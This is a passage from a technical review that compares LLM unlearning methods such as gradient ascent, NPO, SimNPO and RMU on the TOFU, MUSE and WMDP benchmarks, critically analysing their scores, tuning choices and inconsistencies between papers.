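| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | $4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | 0.42 | $4\times10^{-15}$ | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
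| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

GradDiff keeps almost as much utility as NPO, so NPO's advantage here is that it matches the retrained model more closely on the forgotten authors.

The p-values are far smaller on the 10% task because that task has more questions, and they do not mean that gradient ascent did worse there. The gap between the cumulative curves of truth ratios is about 0.3 on both tasks. On the 5% task, the gradient ascent model and the retrained model have the same average truth ratio, 0.66, so comparing averages would not have revealed the failure.

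SimNPO's lead over NPO is smaller than it looks. On the 5% task, NPO's p-value of 0.79 and SimNPO's of 0.99 correspond to gaps of roughly 0.065 and 0.045 between the truth-ratio curves of the unlearned and retrained models, or 13 and 9 questions out of 200. A p-value of 0.99 is also not much better evidence of a match than 0.79. If the two sets of truth ratios were independent samples from one distribution, the p-values would average about 0.5. They can average 0.99 over five runs because both models answer the same questions, which keeps their curves closer together than those of independent samples.

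Three of SimNPO's seven authors also worked on NPO, so they are unlikely to have run the older method carelessly, but their result does not independently confirm it. The two methods' results differed more in the experiment where the model had never seen half of the forget set.

### Which checkpoint the researchers report

The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This helps gradient ascent more than NPO, because gradient ascent's forget quality rises briefly and then collapses, while NPO's levels off. Gradient ascent still missed the threshold on the 5% and 10% tasks, so a poorly chosen stopping point doesn't explain its failure there.

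The choice of epoch matters more when methods score similarly. P-values vary between epochs, so the highest of ten or twenty will tend to overstate how well a method does at a typical epoch. On the 5% task, Fan and colleagues picked NPO's best model from up to twice as many epochs as SimNPO's.

### Damaged answers and a steady utility score

A model can match the retrained one on the forgotten authors after losing much of its accuracy on the others. With NPO on the 5% task, forget quality was 0.79, but ROUGE on the retained authors had fallen from 0.98 to 0.47, and the per-token probability of correct answers about them had fallen from 0.99 to 0.51. Forget quality does not measure this loss because it uses only questions about forgotten authors.

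Model utility does include the retained authors, but they supply only three of its nine scores. SimNPO's result on the 10% task shows how much can cancel out. Utility was 0.62, the same as before unlearning, although retain ROUGE had dropped to 0.54. The scores on real authors and world facts had gone up and made good the loss:

| Score after SimNPO, 10% task | Before | After | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
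| Real authors, probability of the correct choice | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Real authors, truth-ratio score | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| World facts, probability of the correct choice | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| World facts, truth-ratio score | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

If the scores on these two question sets had not changed, utility would have been about 0.58. The scores rose because the probability of the correct answer increased relative to the wrong ones. The model had not learned anything about real authors or world facts, and its written answers on both sets got slightly worse, with ROUGE down by 0.03. The retrained model does not show the same rise in probability, so the rise is a side effect of unlearning.

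Forget quality also does not measure the generated text, so a model can score well while producing odd answers. Fan and colleagues asked their 5% models which award the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had received; the correct answer was the Prix Goncourt. The retrained model generated a made-up "Golden Booker Prize" and the SimNPO model a "Sapphire Literary Award". The NPO model generated a "Paws of Distinction" award, then a remark, introduced by the German word "Hinweis" (note), that the award was fictitious. Several of its other answers also contained stray German words. In two further examples, the NPO model's answer still meant the same as the one it was supposed to forget.

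### Reruns on newer models

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, repeated the TOFU tasks on Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They trained for a fixed five epochs and took NPO's $\beta$ of 0.1 from earlier work.

Their main score is *forget efficacy* rather than TOFU's forget quality. It is the harmonic mean of five measurements on the forget set, scaled to 100. Three of them reward a model for not giving the true answer: low word overlap with it, low probability for it, and few responses that logically imply it. The fourth rises as the truth ratio moves away from 1 in either direction, even though a model that doesn't know the answer should have a ratio close to 1. The fifth is the entropy of the words in the response, which is zero if the model repeats a single word. The calculation doesn't use a retrained model, so a method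 can raise its score by making the true answer less likely than retraining would. Their model utility has extra components, so its values are not comparable with those above.

| Model and method | 1% task: efficacy / utility | 5% task: efficacy / utility | 10% task: efficacy / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent with KL term | 68.7 / 67.8 | 5.4 / 20.1 | 11.2 / 54.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, NPO with KL term | 70.7 / 64.2 | 73.4 / 57.7 | 70.4 / 57.0 |
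| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent with KL term | 75.0 / 36.3 | 0.0 / 36.3 | 1.9 / 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO with KL term | 58.9 / 68.2 | 60.8 / 60.0 | 57.5 / 65.5 |

NPO again does better than gradient ascent on the 5% and 10% tasks. On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, the two methods do about equally well, probably because five epochs on 40 questions involve only a few updates.

After gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B no longer reproduces the true answers on the 5% task, even though the efficacy score is near zero. Word overlap with the true answers is under 2%, and their probability is zero. The score is low because the entropy is only 1 out of 100, meaning that the model repeats itself almost without variation.

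NPO's responses also become more repetitive as the forget set grows. On Llama-2-7B, their entropy for forgotten authors falls from 92 on the 1% task to 68 on the 5% task and 47 on the 10% task, and for retained authors from 95 to 85 and then 71. Retain ROUGE drops from 0.87 to 0.54 and then 0.44 over the same tasks, so the damage Fan and colleagues measured on retained authors also occurs in other runs.

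NPO is no longer the strongest method by these measures. Zare Zade and colleagues train a model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the preceding text, which impairs its recall of facts more than its grammar. On the 5% task with Llama-3.1-8B, their method reached an efficacy of 74.1 and a utility of 71.7. They chose its main setting, the degree of spreading, by experiment, but used a value from the literature for NPO.

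In another test, Llama-2-7B had to forget new groups of fictitious authors one after another. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately in every version of this test. When each request covered 5% or 10% of the authors, NPO began with moderately good scores and then deteriorated with each further request. NPO's slower divergence evidently does not protect a model from repeated unlearning.

Yin and colleagues compared fourteen methods, including SimNPO, on the 10% task with Llama 3 models of three sizes. They measured the gap in log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor. On this measure, 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model stopped short of the retrained model, as NPO did. The exception was GradDiff on the 8B model, where the model's utility collapsed.

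This can be consistent with forget-quality values as high as 0.99 because the two measurements differ. Yin and colleagues examine only the most uncertain position in the original wording of each answer. The truth ratio averages over all the tokens of a paraphrase, most of which contain no secret, so a remaining trace of the fact can easily go undetected. The models also differ. In tests by Koh and colleagues, NPO only just passed the forget-quality threshold with Llama-3.2-1B.

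None of these reruns settles whether NPO or SimNPO ranks higher. In the shared framework of Dorna and colleagues, the ranking also depended on the choice of score.

### Why TOFU is a lenient test

A question and its answer in TOFU together average about 38 tokens, so the 10% forget set has about 15,000 tokens, compared with 800,000 in the standard MUSE news set. Ten epochs on the TOFU set take about 125 updates at the usual batch size of 32, so a loss only has to keep the model stable for that long. The short replies also give the model little room to drift into repetition.

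The model also learned the facts in only about 625 updates, immediately before unlearning, and Maini and colleagues used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size for both stages. Facts learned so recently should be easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training.

An experiment with real people supports this. Zare Zade and colleagues picked people about whom Llama-3-8B had already learned a lot and used the model's answers about them as the forget set. NPO with a KL term reduced utility on comparable people from 61.4 to 27.3, and accuracy on the MMLU exam from 63.8% to 51.8%. On TOFU's 5% task, the same combination reduced Llama-2-7B's utility from 75.9 to 57.7.

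The difference in utility may also come from the choice of retained text. In the experiment with real people, the researchers measured utility on people they had left out of the retain training. TOFU takes its retained test questions from the same pool that supplies the retain-training term, so the score can partly reflect questions the model has just trained on. Even with this advantage, NPO's answers about the retained authors lost about half their overlap with the correct answers.

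## Results on books and news articles

NPO did far better than gradient ascent on TOFU's short questions and answers. It lost that advantage in the MUSE experiments, which involved removing whole news articles and novels, when neither method used a retain term. Both methods then made the model unusable within one pass over the forget set. Adding a retain term kept the model working, but on the news data an outsider could still identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly.

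### The MUSE experiment

The MUSE researchers made the starting models by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the news and ICLM-7B on the Harry Potter novels for five epochs. They then ran gradient ascent and NPO, alone and with each retain term. All runs used AdamW with a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 32 passages, and NPO's $\beta$ was 0.1. Passages in their timing tests had 2,048 tokens, and at that length an epoch takes about 12 updates on the news and 17 on the books. Ten epochs on the news therefore take about as many updates as ten epochs on TOFU's 10% task, but each example is around fifty times as long.

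The retain terms use different text from that behind the retained test questions, so a model cannot maintain its utility by training on the tested facts, as it can on TOFU. The stopping rule is also meant to protect utility. Training ends at the first epoch in which utility falls below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never does.

The scores below come from the second version of the MUSE preprint, posted in July 2024. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 with the same main conclusions. The first table covers the news articles.

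| Method | Epochs | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | PrivLeak (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | – | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 7 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 10 | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
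| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 10 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL term | 10 | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The second table covers the books.

| Method | Epochs | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | PrivLeak (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | – | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
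| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 5 | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL term | 4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |

Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO each reduce the model's utility to zero on both corpora after one epoch. NPO's weight on each example shrinks as the model unlearns it, which helped on TOFU but did not prevent the loss of utility here.

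The gradient-ascent model nevertheless has the best PrivLeak in the news table. Its score of 5.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.49, almost exactly chance. The model predicts forgotten and unseen articles equally badly, so the attack cannot tell them apart. The score also varies between runs. Fan and colleagues got 20.1 when they reran gradient ascent on the news articles.

The numbers of epochs don't match the stopping rule. On the books, the original model's utility is already below the retrained model's, so every run should have stopped after one epoch unless unlearning first improved the model, but the runs with a KL term lasted four and five epochs. On the news, three runs reached the tenth epoch, which the rule allows only if utility stayed at 55.0 or above through the ninth, yet their final utility was between 40 and 46. The procedure must have differed from the description, and the methods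 in the tables were trained for different numbers of epochs.

The paper's text also overstates some of the damage. It describes both methods with retain training as losing all utility, but they kept utility scores of 27.3 and 40.5 on the news articles.

### Opposite failures on the news articles

On the news data, the two retain terms fail in opposite directions, and both leave an outsider able to identify the forgotten articles. With retain training, PrivLeak is +106 to +108, close to its maximum of +113, and a random forgotten article scores as less familiar than a random unseen one about 97% of the time. With the KL term, PrivLeak is about −96, barely different from its value before unlearning, and the forgotten article scores as more familiar about 98% of the time.

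The KL term preserves more utility, about 45 with either forgetting loss, probably because it keeps the model's whole distribution near the original. With retain training, the choice of forgetting loss matters more. MUSE reports 95% confidence intervals for utility on the news of 34.7 to 46.2 for NPO and 21.9 to 33.0 for gradient ascent, so NPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. With the KL term, the losses differ by only 0.6 points on the news. On the books, NPO leads by 7.4 points, but the intervals overlap. These intervals do not include variation between training runs.

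A useful method should remove more of the knowledge it is meant to erase than of the knowledge it is meant to keep. The next table shows how far each knowledge score fell, as a share of its value before unlearning.

| Method | News, forgotten | News, retained | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 48% | 0% | 51% | 11% gain |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 51% | 51% | 100% | 84% |
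| Gradient ascent + KL term | 21% | 19% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO + retain training | 15% | 27% | 100% | 66% |
| NPO + KL term | 23% | 18% | 58% | 33% |

None of these methods was selective on the news articles. Gradient ascent with retain training halved the scores for both the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept. Its forget score of 31.0 was close to the retrained model's 33.1 only because it lost knowledge indiscriminately. NPO with retain training lost a larger share of the knowledge it should have kept than of the knowledge it should have forgotten.

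After NPO with retain training, too, the model almost stopped reciting the articles, with a verbatim score of 1.2, but it still answered most of the questions about them that it could answer before. One such question is which position the politician Stuart McDonald was appointed to (treasurer of the Scottish National Party). This result might satisfy a publisher worried only about copying, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a fact removed.

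### Why the books behave differently

Every combination with a retain term was more selective on the books than on the news, probably because of the retain sets. The news forget and retain sets in MUSE come from a random split, so they share their style, vocabulary and subjects. A KL term that preserves predictions on the retain articles therefore also limits changes on the forget articles. For the books, the retain set is a fan wiki written like an encyclopedia, while the novels consist of narrative and dialogue. Preserving predictions on the wiki pages therefore places less restriction on changes to how the model continues a scene from a novel. With the KL term, verbatim memorization fell from 99.8 to 16 or 17 within five epochs on the books, but only from 58.4 to about 27 in ten epochs on the news.

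The wiki and the novels share characters, places and spells, so lowering the probability of a name in the novels can damage answers about the same name in the wiki. This overlap may explain why utility on the books fell sharply when retain training was the only protection. One epoch reduced it to 10.7 with gradient ascent and 22.8 with NPO.

The amount of retained text may matter as well. The retained text contained 1.6 million tokens for the news, twice the size of the forget set, but only 0.2 million for the books, less than a fifth of the forget set and about three batches of text. The experiment did not vary the amount, so it cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of style.

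PrivLeak is harder to interpret on the books. All six unlearned models have negative scores, which the benchmark defines as too little unlearning, but four of them reproduce none of the text and answer none of the questions. One plausible explanation is that the retrained model's AUC on the books is well above 0.5 because the forgotten passages happen to be harder to predict than the holdout passages. The MUSE paper notes that such differences can occur. If the retrained AUC were 0.64, a collapsed model with an AUC of 0.48, close to chance, would still have a PrivLeak of −25.

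The retained questions on the books also have flaws. One asks which spell opens things, but the listed answer is "Portuguese", apparently because the wiki excerpt explains the origin of the spell's name. A model that named a spell would score zero on this question.

MUSE also tests *Who's Harry Potter*, a method Eldan and Russinovich designed for these novels in 2023. Like MOX, it trains a copy of the model to memorize the forget set, but then moves the original model's next-token probabilities, not its weights, away from the copy's. On the books, it reduced verbatim memorization to 18.0 and kept utility at 63.6, far higher than with any version of gradient ascent or NPO. Knowledge memorization hardly changed, at 55.7. A related method that subtracts the copy's weight changes from the original weights left verbatim memorization at 99.7.

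### Larger and successive removal requests

In the MUSE experiments with gradient ascent, NPO and their versions with a retain term, utility declined as the news forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens.

Part of this decline may come from longer training. At the same batch size, an epoch on 3.3 million tokens takes about 50 updates instead of 12, so training for the same number of epochs gives the model about four times as many updates in which to drift. A comparison with a fixed number of updates would show how much of the damage comes from the amount of text.

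Legal deadlines can force a company to handle removal requests one after another. MUSE gives the example of two people who ask for removal 31 days apart under the European privacy law GDPR, which allows 30 days for each request. The company cannot wait and process both requests together, so it has to unlearn the second person's data from a model it has already modified. Over the four successive requests in the MUSE test, the model's utility tended to fall significantly.

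Fan and colleagues repeated the sequential test with SimNPO. After the same number of requests, SimNPO left the model with less knowledge of the forgotten articles and more of the retained ones than NPO did.

The losses' weights may explain this. If each request uses the latest model as its reference, NPO's weight returns to 1 for every new article, even one that earlier requests have made improbable as a side effect. SimNPO gives such an article a smaller weight from the start. The reset would also explain why NPO's slow divergence within one request does little to protect the model over several requests.

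### SimNPO on single requests

Fan and colleagues also compared SimNPO with NPO on single requests, combining both with retain training.

| Model | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: PrivLeak (%) | News: utility | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 67.0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
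| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.3 |

On books, SimNPO preserved twice as much utility as NPO, a substantial gain. On news, it removed more knowledge than NPO and over-unlearned less, but its PrivLeak of 72.9 is still far outside the accepted range. Its utility on news was only 2.1 points higher than NPO's. That lead is smaller than the difference between this run of the NPO baseline and the one in the original MUSE experiment, which scored 40.5.

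Tuning may also have helped SimNPO. Fan and colleagues searched over its $\beta$, margin $\gamma$ and retain weight and kept the best epoch, but for NPO they used the settings from the MUSE paper.

The comparison also left out NPO with the KL term. In the original experiment, that combination had a utility of 44.6 on the books, with a confidence interval of 36.5 to 52.8 that includes SimNPO's score. Its verbatim and knowledge scores, 17.0 and 25.0, were also close to the retrained model's 14.3 and 28.9, while SimNPO reduced both to zero. For a developer who wants to match the retrained model, NPO with the KL term looks like the better choice on the books.

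The SimNPO paper reports SimNPO's PrivLeak on the books as −31.17 in the text but −19.82 in the table. The value in the text is close to the −30.8 for NPO with retain training in the original experiment, so it may be the NPO baseline's score, printed by mistake. Both values fall outside the accepted range of ±5.

### Newer methods and unstable baselines

On news articles, smoothed gradient ascent, which trains on harmless examples alongside each forget example, did barely better than plain gradient ascent. Pang and colleagues report zero verbatim and knowledge memorization, a PrivLeak of 15.6 and a utility of 1.95. The model had lost more than 96% of its original utility, but they count this as meeting the utility criterion because they require only a score above zero.

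The adapters with bounded weights did much better. Garg and colleagues' sine version removed most of the model's knowledge of the forgotten articles while keeping utility at 42.1, with a PrivLeak of 8.3. The hyperbolic tangent version had a utility of 31.4 and a PrivLeak of 34.7. The sine version is far more selective than any method in the original experiment. Its PrivLeak is still outside the benchmark's tolerance of 5, although Garg and colleagues say it is the only method to satisfy all the criteria.

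Their comparison table lists a utility of 109.4 for GradDiff, although the scale ends at 100, and a PrivLeak of 6.7. The two numbers appear to be swapped, because Pang and colleagues report them the other way round and both papers took them from the same earlier work.

Even after this correction, GradDiff's reported utility on the news articles varies widely between papers. It is 6.7 in that earlier work, 27.3 in the original MUSE experiment, 28.2 in the SimNPO paper and 48.2 in the experiments by Entesari and colleagues. A new method with a utility of 40 could therefore appear much better than GradDiff or clearly worse, depending on which figure is used for comparison.

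Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested gradient ascent and NPO under conditions closer to deployment. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. With $N$ bits, the spacing between neighbouring values in a group of weights $W$ is

$$s=\frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

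If the largest weight in the group is 0.1, the spacing between quantized values is 0.0125 at 4 bits and about 0.0008 at 8 bits. By a rough calculation, ten epochs on the MUSE news data at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ change a weight by at most about 0.0012. At 4 bits, most weights would then round to the same value as before unlearning, which largely cancels the forgetting.

Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with learning rates of at least $10^{-4}$ and merged them into the model before rounding its weights. At 4 bits, this raised utility from 50.2 to 58.1 for NPO with retain training on the books, and from 40.1 to 44.8 for gradient ascent with retain training on the news. For gradient ascent with the KL term on the books, PrivLeak improved from −25.7 to −5.9, and verbatim and knowledge memorization were near zero.

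Even without the adapters, NPO scored 50.2 for utility on the books, more than twice its 22.8 in the original experiment. Better tuning is one possible cause, since Abitante and colleagues searched retain weights from 0.1 to 300. Rounding may also have raised the score by undoing some of the unlearning. They also report using Llama-2-7B for the books, whereas the original experiment used ICLM-7B.

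### Other experiments on copyrighted text

NPO had a clearer advantage over gradient ascent in a smaller experiment on Harry Potter. Pang and colleagues used 400 passages from the first novel as the forget set. Each passage had up to 512 tokens, making the set at most a fifth of the size of the MUSE books set. The models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-2.7B, had first learned the passages through fine-tuning.

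The forgetting score is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models in how much their output overlaps with the real text, so lower is better. The other two measures are perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on nine general benchmarks. Pang and colleagues took the results in the next table from earlier work, except those for their own reference models.

| Model and method | Gap | Perplexity | Accuracy |
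|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before unlearning | 3.66 | 9.0 | 56.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent | 0.46 | 47.3 | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent + KL term | 0.42 | 9.4 | 55.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, NPO | 0.52 | 9.0 | 56.1% |
| OPT-2.7B, before unlearning | 1.53 | 15.6 | 47.6% |
| OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent | 2.73 | $10^{71}$ | 36.7% |
| OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent + KL term | 2.73 | 16.2 | 46.9% |
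| OPT-2.7B, NPO | 1.26 | 19.7 | 46.4% |

With Llama-2-7B, NPO forgot about as much as gradient ascent and left perplexity almost unchanged. With OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent ruined the model and moved it further from the retrained model than it had been before unlearning. Adding the KL term preserved the model's general abilities, but the gap from the retrained model was exactly the same as with gradient ascent alone. With or without the KL term, the unlearned model's output probably had no overlap with the novel, while the retrained model still shared some common phrases with it.

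The gap is a weak measure on its own because a model that no longer predicts language can still get a perfect score. One setting of smoothed gradient ascent achieved a gap of 0 on OPT-2.7B with a perplexity of about $6\times10^{72}$.

Gradient ascent also has a mixed record on other real text. The MUSE paper cites one study in which it made a model unlearn emails from the Enron archive with little damage, and another in which unlearning toxic comments seriously harmed the model.

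Real books pose a further problem for such tests, because a base model may already have learned their content from quotations and summaries. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) avoid this by generating short novels, which the model is trained on and then made to unlearn. The benchmark also includes biographies of real people and synthetic biographies that contain sensitive information.

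## Results on hazardous biology and cybersecurity text

Unlike TOFU and MUSE, WMDP tests the removal of knowledge the model learned during pre-training from sources nobody has listed. The forget set is only a sample of documents on the same subjects, so unlearning has to generalize from these documents to what the model learned elsewhere.

Lowering the probability of text is an imprecise way to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of a scientific paper is ordinary English and general biology, and gradient ascent or NPO lowers the probability of all of it. Li and colleagues want a model to keep general biology and basic computer security while losing the specialist knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The two kinds of knowledge are closely related. For example, an introductory virology course and an expert paper on modifying viruses use many of the same words and facts.

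The retain set does little to help the model distinguish hazardous text from harmless text in the same field. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology papers and programming text for this purpose, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia text. They wanted retained text that differed clearly from the forget set, so that the model would not relearn what it had just unlearned. Fan and colleagues also used general text in their WMDP experiments, as did Wang and colleagues.

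### The baselines of 2024

Li and colleagues released the benchmark together with a method now known as RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning. The first version of their paper called it CUT, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives both names. RMU does not change token probabilities directly. It changes the activations $M_\theta(x)$ in one of the model's layers while the model reads hazardous text, pushing them towards a fixed random vector $u$ scaled by a constant $c$:

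$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\left\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|_2^2\right]$$

A second term keeps the activations on retained text close to their original values. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this forgetting loss has a finite target at which training can stop. CUT had the same structure but took its direction from the difference between prompts describing the model as a novice and as an expert.

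For comparison, Li and colleagues adapted two methods that act on the model's predictions, LLMU and SCRUB. LLMU, by Yao and colleagues, combines gradient ascent with a term for random answers and a term for normal text. SCRUB raises the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The table gives percentages for Zephyr-7B from the first version of Li and colleagues' paper, when the benchmark had 4,157 questions.

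| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | College biology | Virology | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 52.4 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 54.2 | 40.3 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 41.0 | 1.43 |
| RMU (as CUT) | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 7.20 |

Guessing scores 25%, so counting only the points above 25 is more informative. By this measure, LLMU removed 15% of the model's hazardous biology knowledge and 40% of its general knowledge. The model's score on virology, a subject it should have kept, fell by twice as many points as its score on the hazardous biology questions.

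LLMU may have been at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues cut each of its training samples to 200 characters, which in a scientific paper covers little more than the title and the first sentence. SCRUB's result is uncertain because the paper's summary table gives it an MT-Bench score of 7.09, close to the original model's, while the detailed table gives 1.43, which means the model could hardly hold a conversation. The other SCRUB scores also differ slightly between the two tables, so the tables may report different runs. Li and colleagues note earlier evidence that SCRUB does badly when most of the relevant training data is missing from the forget set, as it is here.

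### NPO and SimNPO

Fan and colleagues tested NPO and SimNPO on the biology half of the benchmark, again with Zephyr-7B. There was no public code for running NPO on WMDP, so they adapted their TOFU code.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.57 |

NPO and SimNPO both reached the guessing level, which RMU did not. But NPO removed 44% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and SimNPO removed 32%, compared with 6% for RMU. SimNPO did less damage than NPO, but a developer could hardly release a model that had lost a third of its general knowledge.

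Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers trained, since RMU changes only layers 5, 6 and 7, while NPO and SimNPO change the whole model. Fan and colleagues also concede that methods that drive a model away from its original state are weakest at removing knowledge or a capability, and that SimNPO has not solved this problem.

Their versions of NPO and SimNPO used ordinary training on retained text. A KL term could suit WMDP better, since the model already handles general text well and its behavior there only needs to stay the same. The closest evidence for NPO comes from Zare Zade and colleagues' experiment on real people, whom Llama-3-8B had also learned about in pre-training. There, NPO with a KL term removed 31% of the above-chance MMLU accuracy. This loss is smaller than NPO's loss on the biology text but still large, and the two experiments used different models and forget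 sets.

### Three reruns in 2026

Later researchers compared their own methods with NPO, and their NPO results on the same model differ widely. Tang and Khanna (2026) tested cybersecurity in January, in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both biology and cybersecurity in June, in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, and Wang and colleagues tested both in November. The table omits Ju and colleagues' cybersecurity results, which look similar to their biology results.

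| Method | January: cyber | January: MMLU | June: biology | June: MMLU | November: biology | November: cyber | November: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.440 | 0.581 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.645 | 0.445 | 0.608 |
| Gradient ascent | – | – | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| GradDiff | 0.262 | 0.486 | 0.240 | 0.269 | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| NPO | 0.331 | 0.531 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.482 | 0.341 | 0.440 |
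| SimNPO | 0.289 | 0.526 | – | – | – | – | – |
| RMU | 0.282 | 0.571 | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.409 | 0.304 | 0.424 |

In Tang and Khanna's January results, the methods that lower likelihood did fairly well. SimNPO removed 79% of the above-chance accuracy on cybersecurity and NPO removed 57%, and each lowered above-chance accuracy on MMLU by about a sixth. GradDiff removed more than either, but lowered above-chance accuracy on MMLU by 29%. RMU was still the most selective, but Tang and Khanna took its scores from the published model instead of training it themselves.

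In June, every method in the table destroyed the model's general capabilities. The cybersecurity runs had the same result, with accuracy between 0.246 and 0.266 and MMLU between 0.23 and 0.26.

In November, NPO removed 41% of the model's above-chance accuracy on biology, 53% on cybersecurity and 47% on MMLU. The model therefore lost about the same share of its general knowledge as of its hazardous knowledge.

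RMU can be used to check these experiments because its expected scores are known. The published model has an MMLU score of 0.571, and Fan and colleagues also measured 0.57. Ju and colleagues report that they followed RMU's original protocol, but their version scored 0.230. Wang and colleagues' version scored 0.424 and forgot less biology than it should have. If an experiment does not reproduce the results of a method that is known to work, its result for NPO is weak evidence against NPO.

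### Tuning, trained layers and training length

Fan and colleagues searched for good settings, trying learning rates from $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 7.5. They trained for only 125 steps and gave the retain loss five times the weight of the forgetting loss. Ju and colleagues ran gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO with the default settings of the OpenUnlearning framework, which were chosen for short answers about invented authors and may not suit scientific papers. Wang and colleagues took settings from earlier papers where they could and searched for the rest.

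The choice of $\beta$ matters more on documents, because NPO's weight depends on the total change in log-probability over the whole text. With $\beta=0.1$ and a passage of 500 tokens, the weight falls to about 0.010 once the average token has become 10% less likely. NPO could then almost stop before the model had forgotten anything. A much smaller $\beta$ would bring NPO close to gradient ascent.

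In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GradDiff severely damaged Zephyr-7B, but on the smaller Phi-1.5 it lowered biology accuracy only from 0.53 to 0.46 and MMLU from 0.44 to 0.39. Cybersecurity accuracy on Phi-1.5 rose from 0.33 to 0.40. NPO left biology accuracy on Phi-1.5 almost unchanged, at 0.51. Plain gradient ascent reduced both models to chance accuracy.

Fan and colleagues' explanation about trained layers is plausible but untested. RMU differs from NPO in both its loss and its layers, and separating the two effects would require running NPO on layers 5 to 7 alone. Some indirect evidence supports the broader idea that the location of the updates matters. Ju and colleagues' own method includes a gradient-ascent term with no lower bound, weighted five times as heavily as the term that teaches a safe reply. It trains only small adapters in the last 16 layers, and only along directions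 that retained text hardly uses. Biology accuracy fell to 0.273 while MMLU stayed at 0.565.

That method also trains on retained text. In a test on TOFU, removing this training reduced model utility to zero even with the restriction on update directions still in place, so the restriction is not enough by itself. The earlier experiment with PCGrad and SimNPO on WMDP's biology text suggests that conflict between the forget and retain gradients also causes damage.

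Tang and Khanna improved SimNPO by adding a term that pushes the model's representations of forget text away from those of retained text. Cybersecurity accuracy fell from 0.289 to 0.260, while MMLU fell only from 0.526 to 0.522. The same term helped NPO less, lowering cybersecurity accuracy from 0.331 to 0.318. They also halved the weight on the retain loss in the NPO run, so the added term may not account for all of that drop.

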